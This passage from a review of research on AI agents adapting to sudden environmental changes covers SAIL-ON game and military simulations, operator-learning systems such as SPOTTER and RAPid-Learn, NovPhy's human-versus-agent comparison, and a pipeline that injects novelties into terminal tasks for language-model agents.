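The independent evaluators then ran about 120 trials of 20 games with novelties the team had not seen. Coltrane reported a novelty in 66% of the games that contained one. Its win rate was 50.0% before the changes and 51.8% after. The standard error was 3.6 percentage points, so this difference is not evidence of improvement. But Coltrane kept winning about three times as often as each of its opponents.

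Coltrane did worse in Polycraft. In the independent test, it detected 64% of the novelties but finished the pogo stick in only 34% of the changed games. The team's own tests on the eight novelties below may explain why. Coltrane detected all eight, and its usual score was about 173,000.

| Change | Score in the last 10 games |
|---|---|
| An axe in the inventory | 178,000 |
| Trees produce extra logs | 173,000 |
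| Axes on the ground | 171,000 |
| Rotated recipes | 169,000 |
| A recipe for an axe | 163,000 |
| Some oak trees become jungle trees | 62,000 |
| Fences around the trees | 0 |
| The outer wall consists of a different block | 0 |

The new wall in the last row has no bearing on the task, so an agent could have ignored it and carried on as usual. Coltrane detected the wall but then apparently ran out of planning time because it had to form hypotheses about so many new objects. It failed on the fences because of a problem with the game's movement command. OpenMIND simply broke the fences, which was much easier than understanding them.

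Loyall and colleagues report that the 2025 version recovered its earlier performance, and sometimes exceeded it, in a formal external evaluation and in their own demonstrations. Holder and colleagues note that its demonstrations used Monopoly and ViZDoom.

### Changes the designers had listed

HYDRA's lists of adjustable values are the easiest to check. In the pogo-stick task, the list had four values: the yields of logs, platinum, diamonds and saplings. HYDRA succeeded with the extra logs because it could adjust the log yield. Its repair search could not have corrected the stick recipe, though, because the list did not include the number of planks used to make a stick, which is also a single number. The agent would have had to obtain the new recipe from the game.

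OpenMIND's rotation of recipes also looks like preparation for a known novelty. Loyall and colleagues' tests include rotated recipes too, which suggests that both teams had seen them among the Polycraft developers' examples. Avoiding a troublesome object or removing an obstacle is much more general, because the designers don't have to guess which object will cause the trouble.

The 2022 version of Coltrane had programs for dice, cards, prices, colors and the board layout. Each could vary in many ways, but only within limits. Loyall and colleagues give the example of a die that can land on "Go to Boardwalk" instead of a number. Coltrane's hierarchy could in principle include such a die, but their experiments modeled only numbered dice.

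The later claim that Coltrane works "without any domain-specific anticipation of the novelty" is important because editing the program that describes a domain removes the need to list the domain's changeable parts in advance. However, the designers still write the original program, and preferring small edits favors changes that the program's existing variables can describe.

Some restriction is reasonable, as Langley argued about inductive bias. HYDRA can repair a model after one episode largely because it considers few changes, and Coltrane's trouble with the wall shows what can happen when an agent considers too many. But a restriction that the designers choose for each domain also reflects their guesses about what will change there.

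None of these agents had to invent a term for something its inputs didn't describe. Polycraft gave OpenMIND the name of the axe, and Coltrane learned how holding an axe changes the action cost of breaking a tree. If the game had shown the burning table as an ordinary table, the agents would have had no term for the difference.

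## Agents that learn new actions when planning fails

Repairing a model helps only if some small edit produces a plan that works. Sometimes no edit does, either because no sequence of the agent's operators reaches the goal or because its plan keeps failing for a reason its model can't represent. The agent can then set its operators aside and experiment with basic movements. Reinforcement learning suits this search, but a learner that gets a reward only for finishing the whole task may need millions of attempts. Several research groups have therefore used the planner to give the learner the much smaller task of reaching any situation from which planning works again.

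### SPOTTER

*SPOTTER* (Sarathy, Kasenberg et al., 2020) describes an agent in a grid world of two rooms separated by a locked door. The agent has to open the door, but a ball is blocking it. The agent's operators, such as "go to the key" and "pick up the ball", refer to objects rather than grid cells. The operator for putting something down leaves it unknown whether the door will be blocked afterwards, so no sequence of operators is certain to clear the door, and the planner finds no plan.

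Sarathy and colleagues call this the operator discovery problem. The agent has a set of facts F that can be true or false, a set of operators O, and a goal that it could reach through basic movements but not through any plan. It must construct new operators O′, along with a policy for carrying out each one, so that a plan exists using O and O′ together. SPOTTER does this in five steps:

1. The agent moves around, at first randomly. After each movement, it checks whether the planner can reach the goal from the new position.
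2. Eventually it happens to move the ball out of the way. The planner now finds a plan: go to the key, pick it up, go to the door, use the key.
3. The agent works backward through this plan to find the facts the plan depends on, such as the door not being blocked and the agent's hands being free. These facts become a sub-goal.
4. A separate learner gets a reward of 1 for reaching the sub-goal and 0 otherwise. It learns from the same movements the agent makes while exploring.
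5. The agent looks for conditions from which the learner reliably reaches the sub-goal. These become the preconditions of a new operator, and the sub-goal becomes its effects.

"Reliably" means that the learner's expected discounted reward, averaged over all states that match the conditions, is above 0.9, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the reward comes once, on arrival, a state 11 steps from the sub-goal has a value of 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, and a state 12 steps away has 0.895. The threshold therefore selects conditions from which the agent usually needs about 11 steps or fewer.

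The resulting operators can be far more specific than those a person would write, though more exploration helps. Sarathy and colleagues print one with more than 140 preconditions, most of which specify which numbered objects are in the agent's room or directly in front of it. In a run of 50,000 episodes, a single learner produced 9,049 versions of an operator, and by episode 30,000 more general versions had replaced almost all the early ones.

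The main experiment had three puzzles: a locked door, a locked door behind a ball, and the same blocked door with a new goal of reaching a green square in the far room. SPOTTER played them in order for 10,000, 20,000 and 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged its rewards over 10 runs. They compared it with three ordinary reinforcement learners, two of which could also use SPOTTER's high-level actions. SPOTTER earned more reward within these episode limits. The other learners took about 800,000 to 1,000,000 episodes to converge, but then did better than SPOTTER, because the quickest solution does not always pass through a planner's sub-goals.

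In the third puzzle, SPOTTER used its new operator in a plan for the green square without further learning, which shows why it is useful to store the result as an operator. The operator's underlying policy is much less flexible because it is tied to exact grid cells. Sarathy and colleagues say it would not work if the door moved by even one cell.

### RAPid-Learn and the rubber tree

RAPid-Learn, by Goel and colleagues, covers the case where an agent's plan fails in practice. Its main example is a version of the pogo-stick task on a 12-by-12 grid. The agent normally gets rubber by holding a tree tap in front of any tree. Then ordinary trees stop giving rubber and a rubber tree appears. The agent has to place the tap in front of the rubber tree and extract the rubber while facing the tap.

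The planner still uses the old model, so it produces the old plan. The agent discovers the problem when it extracts rubber and none appears in its inventory. It then starts a reinforcement learner with these rewards:

- **+1,000** for reaching a state from which it can resume the plan and finish the task.
- **−350** for reaching a state that would let it resume, except that the planner can no longer reach the goal.
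- **−1** for every other step.

The penalty of 350 matters because wood is limited. An agent that crafts too many sticks while experimenting may get the rubber but have too little wood left for the pogo stick.

The agent can resume the plan by achieving what the failed operator should have achieved, or by reaching a state from which it can carry out a later step. In another variant, breaking a tree no longer yields a log, but a new "scrape" action yields four planks. The agent can't get the log its plan calls for, but it can use the planks to continue from the next step.

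RAPid-Learn also assumes that something new probably caused the failure. In up to 30% of training episodes, the agent first follows a plan to a new object. While exploring, it favors new actions and the action that failed. In the rubber example, it learns to place the tap, stand in front of it and extract the rubber. It stores this policy as a substitute for the failed operator. The next step in the old plan then fails too, because the agent can't break a rubber tree, so it has to learn a second policy.

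Goel and colleagues compared RAPid-Learn with two transfer learners, networks that had mastered the ordinary game and kept training after the change. The table gives the average number of time steps each needed to adapt, with its success rate afterwards in brackets. The averages cover 10 trials, and the RAPid-Learn figures are for the version that most favors new actions it has rarely tried.

| Change | RAPid-Learn | Actor-critic transfer | Policy reuse |
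|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber tree | 28,500 (95%) | Did not converge | Did not converge |
| Trees need an axe, and the crafting table is on fire | 4,020 (97%) | 176,000 (93%) | 808,000 (92%) |
| Trees need an axe that the agent must find | 2,350 (95%) | 98,000 (90%) | 557,000 (92%) |
| Crafting table on fire, and the agent must find water | 8,610 (98%) | 167,000 (90%) | 790,000 (94%) |
| Trees yield planks instead of logs | 6,820 (86%) | 68,600 (93%) | 193,000 (94%) |

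RAPid-Learn adapted at least ten times faster wherever a comparison is possible, probably because it had to learn only the detour, while the other agents had to adjust a policy for the whole game. In the last row, however, its success rate was lower. Its speed there did not come from guided exploration, since a version without guidance learned to use the planks in 1,720 steps and then succeeded 96% of the time. Guidance seems to have helped most with the rubber tree, where the unguided version took 37,300 steps, but results varied so much between trials that the difference could be due to chance.

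### NovGrid and NovelGym

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) is one of two test environments that make it easier to compare agents like these. It adds sudden changes to MiniGrid, the grid world that SPOTTER used, and classifies them partly by their effect on the best solution. A barrier makes the best solution longer, a shortcut makes it shorter, and a delta leaves its length the same. For example, if a door needs one key, requiring a second key is a barrier, requiring no key is a shortcut, and requiring a different key is a delta.

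This classification helps predict how an agent will notice the change. A barrier or a delta often makes the old behavior fail, but it still works after a shortcut, so an agent that has stopped exploring may never discover the better route. NovGrid comes with 11 sample changes, including one in which the agent moves two cells at a time and another in which carrying an object slows it down.

NovelGym includes 12 changes that can be used to test planners, reinforcement learners and agents that combine the two. Its software for combined agents is neurosymbolic, meaning that it joins symbolic reasoning with neural networks. A knowledge base holds the operators, a planner uses them to build a plan, an executor carries out each step, and a recovery component takes over when a step fails. The recovery component can use a reinforcement learner, which works from raw observations instead of symbolic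 facts. Much of the same research group published a broader architecture that year in *A neurosymbolic cognitive architecture framework for handling novelties in open worlds* (Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, 2024), which covers detection as well as adaptation.

Results for the combined approach were more mixed in the NovelGym experiments. Goel and colleagues compared a version of RAPid-Learn with a transfer learner that used the same learning algorithm, over 10 runs. They measured how long each agent took to adapt and how much longer it then took to make a pogo stick than before the change.

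| Change | Steps to adapt, RAPid-Learn | Steps to adapt, transfer | Extra steps per pogo stick, RAPid-Learn | Extra steps per pogo stick, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees need an axe | 68,000 | 114,000 | 117 | 63 |
| Trader keeps its distance | 96,000 | 351,000 | 123 | 89 |
| Fences around the trees | 66,000 | 702,000 | 169 | 91 |
| Crafting table on fire | 252,000 | 127,000 | 143 | 103 |

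(The paper's formula for the extra steps subtracts in the opposite order, but its results make sense only when read this way.)

Both agents ended with success rates of 92% or more. RAPid-Learn adapted faster to three of the four changes, but the transfer learner adapted to the fire twice as fast. This contradicts the paper's statement that the combined agents adapted faster to every change. RAPid-Learn's solutions were longer in every case, possibly because it returns to its original plan after each detour, while a transfer learner can reorganize the whole task.

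RAPid-Learn took far more steps to adapt in NovelGym than in its own paper, but the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. NovelGym checks progress every 4,800 steps and requires five good results, so the shortest adaptation time it can record is 24,000 steps.

### WorldCloner's rules and imagined experience

WorldCloner learns its own operators, whereas SPOTTER and RAPid-Learn start with operators that people wrote. Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*. It combines a neural network that chooses actions with symbolic rules that predict what those actions do. Each rule specifies an action, its effect, and the range in which each feature of the state must fall for the rule to apply.

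Suppose the agent is facing right and moves forward from column 2 to column 3. WorldCloner writes a rule, for column 2 only, that moving forward raises the column number by 1. If moving forward has the same effect in column 6, WorldCloner extends the rule to columns 2 to 6, even though it has not tested columns 3 to 5. If the agent later hits a wall in column 4, WorldCloner splits the rule into one for columns 2 and 3 and one for columns 5 and 6, then adds a rule that moving forward in column 4 has no effect. In an empty grid, this method made almost perfect predictions after about 2,000 steps.

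Once the agent has mastered its task, it stops learning and only checks its rules. If the same rule fails twice in a row, the agent treats this as a sign that the world has changed and starts revising the rules and retraining the network. It retrains on both real steps and "imagined" ones, which it generates by applying the rules to made-up sequences of actions. Balloch and colleagues used two imagined steps for every three real ones, because the agent did not fully recover when they used more.

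In one test, the yellow key stops opening a door and a blue key opens it instead. When the yellow key fails, WorldCloner deletes the rule that it unlocks the door. The agent then repeatedly reaches the door in imagination without getting through, so its network assigns that position a lower value and the agent tries other actions. Eventually the agent picks up the blue key, finds that it works, and gains a new rule to use in its imagined practice.

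The comparison agents were PPO, which is the same type of learner but without rules or imagination, and DreamerV2, which learns a neural model of the world and trains its policy only on imagined experience. The table shows how many real steps each needed, averaged over three runs.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
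| Lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | Did not adapt | 83,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

Every agent that adapted finished with a score between 0.97 and 0.99. WorldCloner clearly improved on PPO, but DreamerV2 learned about the key in about half as many real steps as WorldCloner. WorldCloner needed less computation, updating its policy 1.63 million times for the new key, compared with 382 million for DreamerV2. There were only three runs, and their results varied widely, so the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence of real differences between the agents.

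The harmless lava opened a shorter route to the goal. DreamerV2 never found this route, even after 2.5 million steps, because its model still predicted that lava was deadly. Its policy therefore avoided the lava and never produced the evidence that would have corrected the model. The other two agents sometimes varied their behavior enough to step on the lava, but they took more than 25,000 steps to start responding to the change.

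WorldCloner can correct a rule after one observation but still needs almost a million steps to recover from a change of keys. The agent can infer from the corrected rule that the yellow key is useless, but not that the blue one works. It can't learn this through imagination either, because no rule contains that fact. Even after the agent discovers that the blue key works, it has to retrain a network. By contrast, HYDRA's planner can use a repaired model immediately, although HYDRA's repairs only changed numbers.

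### Letting the learner call the planner

RAPid-Learn has to work out in advance which states would let it resume its plan. In *Learning to Bridge the Gap*, Li, Kumar and colleagues (2024) instead give the learner an action called CallPlanner, which hands control to the planner until it reaches the goal, gets stuck again or runs out of time. The learner gets a reward of 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, and has to learn from this when to call the planner.

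In one simulation, a robot must walk along a row of cells and switch on a light, but a door blocks the way and the robot's model contains no doors. If opening the door takes two actions, the reward arrives on the third, because CallPlanner counts as a single action however far the robot then walks. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.8, that reward is worth 0.8², or 0.64, at the start. If the learner had to make ten more moves and flip the switch itself, the reward would arrive on the thirteenth action and be worth 0.8¹², or about 0.07. CallPlanner therefore gives the learner a much stronger signal that opening the door was useful.

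Li and colleagues also limit what the learner observes to the nearest object it can interact with. A policy for opening one door then works on the next, because the policy doesn't depend on the other doors. In tests with two to four doors, the robot alternated between planning and using its learned policy.

Li and colleagues ran eight trials in each of three settings: the row of cells, a building with up to 25 rooms, and a coffee-making task in which the robot must rotate a jug before grasping it. In the first two, the method converged after about 150 attempts of up to 100 actions each. It strongly outperformed pure planning, random behavior and a reinforcement learner with no planner, though the paper reports reward curves rather than success rates. Without CallPlanner, the robot learned to handle a small building but got stuck after the first door in larger ones. They did not compare their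 method directly with RAPid-Learn. They trained a single policy for all novelties, which they say would not work where several different kinds occur.

### Planning with untested operators

In *Curiosity-Driven Imagination*, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz (2025) return to learning operators, but their agent uses them before it has a working solution. Whenever an action changes the symbolic facts, the agent writes an operator for that change and generalizes it to other objects. After picking up an apple, for example, it may assume that it can also pick up an orange. It then plans with these untested operators and rewards the reinforcement learner for each step of the imagined plan that the learner achieves. Between steps, the learner gets a curiosity reward for reaching states that a neural network predicted badly.

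After a change, an agent can make its operators too general. Suppose a closed door stops a robot from reaching a table. An operator for reaching any location would imply that the robot can still reach the table, so the agent excludes the table from that operator. If it later reaches the table when the door is open, it can write a separate operator with the open door as a precondition. The agent also raises the cost of the operators in its imagined plan by 5% whenever its recent rewards fail to improve, which gradually pushes the planner toward other routes.

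Lorang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that puts a can in a bin. They introduced five obstacles one at a time, including a locked door in front of the bin and a light that had gone out. Each agent trained until it succeeded 80% of the time or had taken 500,000 steps, and the researchers averaged the results over 10 runs. Reinforcement learning alone never succeeded. The new method reached a higher final success rate than RAPid-Learn and two other combined systems on all five obstacles, and it adapted fastest on four. HyGOAL, an earlier system, adapted faster to the locked door, probably because opening the door requires a rare sequence of events, and the new method must experience that sequence before it can use it in a plan.

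The agent still needed tens of thousands of steps for each obstacle. Planning also slowed as the agent accumulated operators, and nothing required it to test its generalizations in the real environment.

### The terms behind the new skills

All five systems learn to do something their original models did not cover, but none of them adds a predicate to its vocabulary.

| System | What the agent adds | The terms it uses |
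|---|---|---|
| SPOTTER | An operator and a policy | Predicates in the original model |
| RAPid-Learn | A policy that replaces a failed operator | Network inputs, including new objects and actions that the environment supplies |
| WorldCloner | Rules and a retrained policy | A fixed list of features, such as color, position and whether a door is locked |
| Bridge policy | A policy | Features of the nearest object, which the environment supplies |
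| Curiosity-Driven Imagination | Operators and a policy | Entities and predicates in the original model |

In the operator discovery problem, as defined, the agent adds operators to its model but leaves the set of facts unchanged. SPOTTER could describe its sub-goal because its designers had already given it a predicate for a blocked door. Without that predicate, the planner could not have distinguished a blocked door from a clear one, and the agent could not have recorded the effect of moving the ball.

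RAPid-Learn's policies go beyond its symbolic vocabulary. The agent has no predicate for standing one block away from a tree, but it learns to stand there. It can because the network takes distances and inventory counts as input, and because the environment adds the rubber tree to the agent's observations and "place tree tap" to its list of actions. For the burning crafting table, the observations even include whether the fire is on.

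The disadvantage is that the planner keeps its old operator for extracting rubber, so each time the agent needs rubber, it tries the old action, fails, and only then uses the learned policy. Repeating the failed action is harmless in a game but could damage a robot. The planner also can't predict the learned policy's side effects, such as the agent ending up in front of a tree it can't break. Goel and colleagues were working on turning the learned policies into operators, which they call "non-trivial" with neural networks.

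The goal stayed fixed in most of these experiments. Sarathy and colleagues changed it between SPOTTER's puzzles, and in Li and colleagues' building, the room the agent had to reach varied from task to task. Unlike de Blanc's agent, these agents never had to translate a goal into new terms, because the existing predicates could express every goal.

To handle the burning table, a planner would need a predicate such as "on fire" and a way to compute it from the agent's observations. Li and colleagues note that earlier research developed methods for learning predicates as well as operators, but they wrote their own by hand. RAPid-Learn's network already receives the fire's status as an input, but the system would still need to recognize that this input determines whether crafting works and make it a precondition.

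## What the final evaluations found

SAIL-ON held three major evaluations, each with more domains and more types of novelty than the one before. In the program's final phase, agents also had to name the type of each novelty in terms they shared with the evaluators. Holder and colleagues draw several lessons from these evaluations but say the full results are beyond the scope of their article. They refer readers to the program's GitHub repository and to a 2022 symposium, held a year before the program ended. Readers can partly check the lessons against papers by individual teams.

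### Detection, characterization and performance

An agent's performance after a change did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the change. Because detection takes time and computation, Holder and colleagues recommend that agents balance looking for novelties against doing the task.

The Monopoly agent that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues built fits this pattern. Across the nine kinds of change in its independent test, the correlation between its detection rate and its win rate is only about 0.17, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This is weak evidence, because there are only nine points and some changes did far more damage than others, which could hide a benefit from detection. A fairer test would compare, for a single change, the trials in which the agent noticed it with those in which it didn't.

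Holder and colleagues also report that characterization did not significantly improve adaptation. One possible reason is that the eight types in the hierarchy are too broad to guide a repair. An agent that correctly labels the new stick recipe an interaction novelty still doesn't know how many planks it needs. If so, a diagnosis more specific than the type of change could still help, such as Langley's test for whether a current or a propeller is pushing the vehicle off course.

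### People and agents in NovPhy

In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) compared 11 agents with human players in Angry Birds. They combined five physical scenarios with eight changes, one for each type in the hierarchy. In the scenarios, the player has to destroy a pig with a single force, with several forces, or by making an object roll, fall or slide onto it.

Each of the 40 combinations has normal levels and changed levels that need different solutions, so repeating the old shot doesn't work. The changed levels also can't be solved by avoiding the novelty. In one rolling level, wooden balls become magnetic, and the player has to use their attraction to get a stone ball up a ramp.

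The agents played 40 trials of each combination, and each trial had up to 40 normal levels followed by 40 changed ones. Three agents followed hand-written strategies from an Angry Birds competition, and one shot at random. Another tried combinations of target, trajectory and delay until one worked. The other six were three versions each of two neural networks, a deep Q-network and a "relational" network. One version stayed fixed after training, one kept training after the change, and one used NAPPING, an add-on for open-world learning.

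The human players were 47 volunteers aged 20 to 35, none of them experienced at the game. Each played ten trials, and each trial had one to four normal levels followed by only four changed ones.

The players correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, usually on the first changed level. The researchers told seven of the agents when the change happened, so only the hand-written and random agents had to detect it. The best of these, Datalab, correctly detected it in about 45% of trials.

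The next table shows how often people and agents passed the levels in the second half of the changed period (the last two levels for people and the last 20 for agents).

| Change | People | Q-network, fixed | Q-network, keeps training | Q-network with NAPPING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs or blocks have a new color | 95% | 65% | 66% | 79% |
| A fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 6% | 21% | 73% |
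| An upward air current gets stronger | 78% | 7% | 13% | 56% |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69% | 10% | 24% | 75% |
| The slingshot is on the right | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gravity is reversed | 92% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| The air current pushes down instead of up | 78% | 7% | 9% | 45% |
| A storm starts after the first bird dies | 76% | 27% | 21% | 21% |
| **Average** | **84%** | **15%** | **19%** | **44%** |

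People did much better than the agents on average, even though they had a tenth as many changed levels to practice on. Their pass rate rose from about 65% on the first two changed levels to 84% on the last two. The NAPPING agents beat them only on the magnets, and only after more than the four levels that people had. In the journal version, Pinto, Gamage and colleagues (2024) also conclude that agents that can adapt typically do so more slowly than people.

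The zeros came from the trajectory planner, a separate tool supplied with the test that calculates how to release the bird so that it reaches a chosen target. The planner works only under the game's normal settings, and the NAPPING agents could not adjust it. Under reversed gravity, the random agent had a pass rate of 3%, higher than any of the other ten agents. NAPPING helped a good deal when the solution was a different shot that the planner could calculate, but hardly at all when the planner was wrong.

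The human players had two advantages in this comparison. Every trial contained a change, and they had to report after each level whether they had noticed one, so they had good reason to expect it. They also knew from daily life how fans and magnets behave. These advantages may explain part of the gap in detection, but they don't seem to explain why an agent would fail 40 levels in a row because the slingshot has moved.

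NovPhy also complicates the lesson about detection. Gamage and colleagues found only one combination, the stronger air current in the single-force scenario, in which players' adaptation was independent of whether they had noticed the change. A slight adjustment of the angle was enough there. But players noticed nearly all the other changes, so there were few people who had missed them to compare with. In some combinations, players who took longer to notice also tended to pass fewer levels. Noticing sooner may have helped, or the better players may have been quicker both to notice and to adapt.

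### New activities in video

Holder and colleagues call interactive and perceptual domains fundamentally different. An agent in a game can act to find out more, while a program that classifies videos needs someone to provide labels.

Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2022), in *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World*, studied this situation with Kinetics, a large collection of YouTube clips labeled by activity. Its makers released it in stages, with roughly 400, 600 and then 700 activities. In the resulting test, KOWL-718, a program starts with 409 activities and meets the other 309 in ten batches. Each batch has four steps:

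1. The program labels the new videos, answering "unknown" for any activity it doesn't recognize.
2. It ranks the training videos by how much it wants to know their labels.
3. It receives the true labels for none, half or all of them, and may update itself.
4. It labels the videos again.

The ranking is the closest the program comes to an experiment, because it can request information about a puzzling clip but can't have the person in the clip repeat the action more slowly.

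In each program, a large network turned a video into a list of features, and a smaller classifier turned the features into a label. Prijatelj and colleagues used two large networks, X3D and TimeSformer, which were trained on the original Kinetics-400 clips and then left unchanged. One type of classifier was a small neural network that labeled a video "unknown" when its confidence fell below a threshold. Another, GMM-FINCH, sorted the unknown videos into clusters that might correspond to new activities.

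All the programs got worse at classification as new activities arrived, even those that received every label. Prijatelj and colleagues blame the frozen features, which contained too little information about the later activities. If ironing hair and brushing hair have nearly the same features, for example, labels do little to help the classifier tell them apart. Receiving all the labels instead of none made only a slight difference for the small neural networks. This may be partly because the researchers had time for just one training pass through the data per batch.

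Detection was also poor, although accuracy alone could make it look excellent. The sixth batch included 34,287 training videos of familiar activities and 1,870 of new ones, so a program that never answered "unknown" would be 94.8% accurate at telling familiar from new. GMM-FINCH almost never answered "unknown" when it received all the labels. Prijatelj and colleagues therefore added two measures of how closely the answers track the truth, and a program that always gives the same answer scores zero on both.

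Normalized mutual information, one measure of how well the programs sorted the unknown videos into the right groups, runs from 0 to 1. Most scores were below 0.1, and the best program, GMM-FINCH without any labels, stayed below 0.4. It was also the quickest to react to new activities, but perhaps only because it answered "unknown" so readily.

The history of Kinetics shows why a program sometimes can't do without labels. When the makers expanded the collection, they moved some clips from "brushing hair" to "combing hair". The clips themselves had not changed, so no program could have discovered from them that the difference between a brush and a comb now mattered. (Prijatelj and colleagues avoided this problem in their own test by using the latest labels throughout.)

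They also altered the original clips in six ways that didn't change the activity shown, such as blurring them, rotating them or inverting their colors. Both large networks became less accurate, especially on clips that were rotated or had inverted colors. A robot that controlled its own camera could turn it upright, but a program that only receives recordings has to work with them as they are.

The study supports Holder and colleagues' description of perceptual tasks but doesn't directly test their claim. It includes no interactive task for comparison, and frozen features would be a handicap in a game too.

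### A military simulation

DARPA had planned a military application, and *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes what each type of novelty could mean in a mission where a fighter jet attacks an ammunition store guarded by surface-to-air missiles. If the missiles gain range, an agent that doesn't recognize the change keeps sending aircraft, and the enemy keeps shooting them down.

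*Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, a 2024 conference paper by Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, reports tests of HYDRA, the agent that repairs its models by adjusting their values, on a similar mission. HYDRA's aircraft had to destroy a radar station without being shot down. Each campaign lasted 20 battles, and a randomly chosen change appeared in one battle and remained in effect afterward. The baseline was the same agent without detection or repair.

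In the games, HYDRA compared its predictions with observations step by step. In the military simulators, several aircraft act at once in continuous time, so the predicted and observed steps do not line up. HYDRA therefore compared only the end of each battle with its prediction, including which aircraft survived and what happened to the enemy. An unexpected loss of an aircraft added 10 to the inconsistency score. HYDRA repaired its model between battles, so it could still lose an aircraft the first time it encountered a change.

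Chao and colleagues used two simulators, one of them more realistic and much noisier. The table gives HYDRA's results after the change:

| Change | Target destroyed, realistic simulator | Aircraft survived, realistic simulator | Target destroyed, simpler simulator | Aircraft survived, simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A protected site is near the target | 5% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Enemy missiles have a longer range | 9% | 64% | 100% | 50% |
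| The target is harder to destroy | 64% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Severe weather | 71% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Enemy aircraft patrol a new area | – | – | 100% | 50% |
| An advanced enemy aircraft appears | – | – | 100% | 50% |

In the realistic simulator, the baseline never destroyed the target after any of the four changes. The 5% in the first row is a good result, because an agent that finds a protected site, such as a town or an embassy, next to its target should abort the mission. HYDRA destroyed the protected site in 5% of battles, while the baseline destroyed it in all of them. A news report after the battle announced this change, so HYDRA did not have to detect it from the fighting.

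The longer missile range was much harder for HYDRA to handle. Its revised route sometimes still entered the missiles' range, where an aircraft might or might not escape. HYDRA's model predicted that every aircraft would survive and could not represent an even chance of survival, so when an aircraft was lost, no repair to the model could remove the mismatch between prediction and outcome.

Looking for novelties also hurt HYDRA's performance. In the realistic simulator, before the missile range changed, it raised false alarms in 22% of battles and destroyed the target in 78%. In the campaigns with the tougher target, the figures were 17% and 83%. The baseline destroyed the target every time. Each pair adds up to 100%, which suggests that the false alarms and the failed missions were the same battles. Chao and colleagues say that HYDRA's model did not yet cover all the simulator's ordinary variation.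 These results fit Holder and colleagues' point that detection has drawbacks an agent must weigh.

HYDRA also made errors in characterization. It sometimes mistook the new patrol area and the advanced aircraft for a longer missile range, since all three led to lost aircraft and an intact target. It made the same repair each time, raising the missile range in its model by one grid cell. The new route stayed further from the missiles and, by accident, from the enemy aircraft as well. The table shows the same results for all three changes, so the wrong diagnosis did no harm, but only because the enemy aircraft were close to the missiles.

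The experiment is good evidence that HYDRA can find the right repair quickly in a noisy simulation, but much weaker evidence that it could cope with a change the researchers had not anticipated. They chose by hand what HYDRA could repair: areas of bad weather, no-fly zones, protected sites near the target, missile ranges and the durability of enemy units. Four of the six changes match an item on this list. Four of the paper's seven authors had also helped write Chadwick and colleagues' catalog of military novelties.

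### Robust and antifragile systems

Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues distinguished weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* (2024). They argue that a fully developed system should be antifragile, which means that it withstands disruptions, as a robust system does, and also adapts quickly and becomes better at handling them. Their example is the immune system, which usually responds faster to an infection the body has had before.

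SAIL-ON's agents were robust to some changes, and several adapted quickly. HYDRA often needed only a single battle to adapt, and the NAPPING agents recovered much of their performance on most of the changes in NovPhy. The agents adapted quickly largely when their existing components could represent the change. When those components could not, as with the moved slingshot, the agents did not improve even after 40 attempts.

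None of these results shows an agent becoming better at handling novelty itself. The standard SAIL-ON trial could not have shown this, because the agent returned to its saved model after every trial, erasing whatever it might have learned about dealing with the next change. NovPhy followed the same rule. If antifragility marks the strong form, the results show SAIL-ON's agents reaching at most one of the two lower forms.

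KOWL-718 comes closer to a suitable test because its programs kept what they had learned through ten batches of new activities. The programs performed worse over time, but the task also became harder as the number of activities grew.

It is also unclear how much antifragility is reasonable to expect. An agent that has learned to deal with magnets may be no better prepared for a storm. It could, however, improve at more general skills, such as choosing informative experiments or recognizing when a trusted component has stopped working. To measure this, evaluators would have to give an agent several unrelated changes in a row, reset it only after the last one, and check whether it recovered from the later changes faster than an agent that had not faced the earlier ones.

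## Language-model agents in changed environments

SAIL-ON's agents described their worlds in terms their designers had chosen. A language-model agent seems not to have this limit. Its model has learned words for almost everything people write about, and in a terminal, the text interface to a computer, it can run any command it can write. If the agent reads "the crafting table is on fire", it can consider using water without needing a new predicate for fire.

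A language model can have a word for something and still fail to use it at the right moment. It may assume that log files contain ordinary text, or that the usual command will start a server, even though the task instructions mention neither. If such an assumption fails, the agent may carry on as if nothing had happened until somebody points out the change, and then understand it perfectly well.

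### Breaking an assumption on purpose

Singh and colleagues describe a terminal task as a triple (I, E, G), where I is the instruction, E is the computer environment, and G is a program that checks the result. A successful run in E depends on assumptions that the instruction doesn't guarantee. An environmental novelty changes E into E′ so that one of these assumptions becomes false, while I and G stay the same and the task remains solvable.

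This is close to DARPA's definition, except that the assumptions come from what an agent did and not from a written model. With P as the share of attempts that succeed, the adaptation gap is

Δ = P(original task) − P(changed task).

Singh and colleagues' pipeline, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), produces pairs of original and changed tasks. GPT-5.5, a model that OpenAI released in April 2026, performs every role in it:

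1. A solver attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. An analyzer reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them. These concern what the agent observes, which tools it has, what it may or can do, and how the environment responds.
3. A generator proposes changes that would each make an assumption false.
4. An implementer edits the environment and writes a new solution. AGNI keeps the change only if the new solution works and the original one fails.
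5. The solver attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, every success must show adaptation to the change, and no attempt may cheat the grader.

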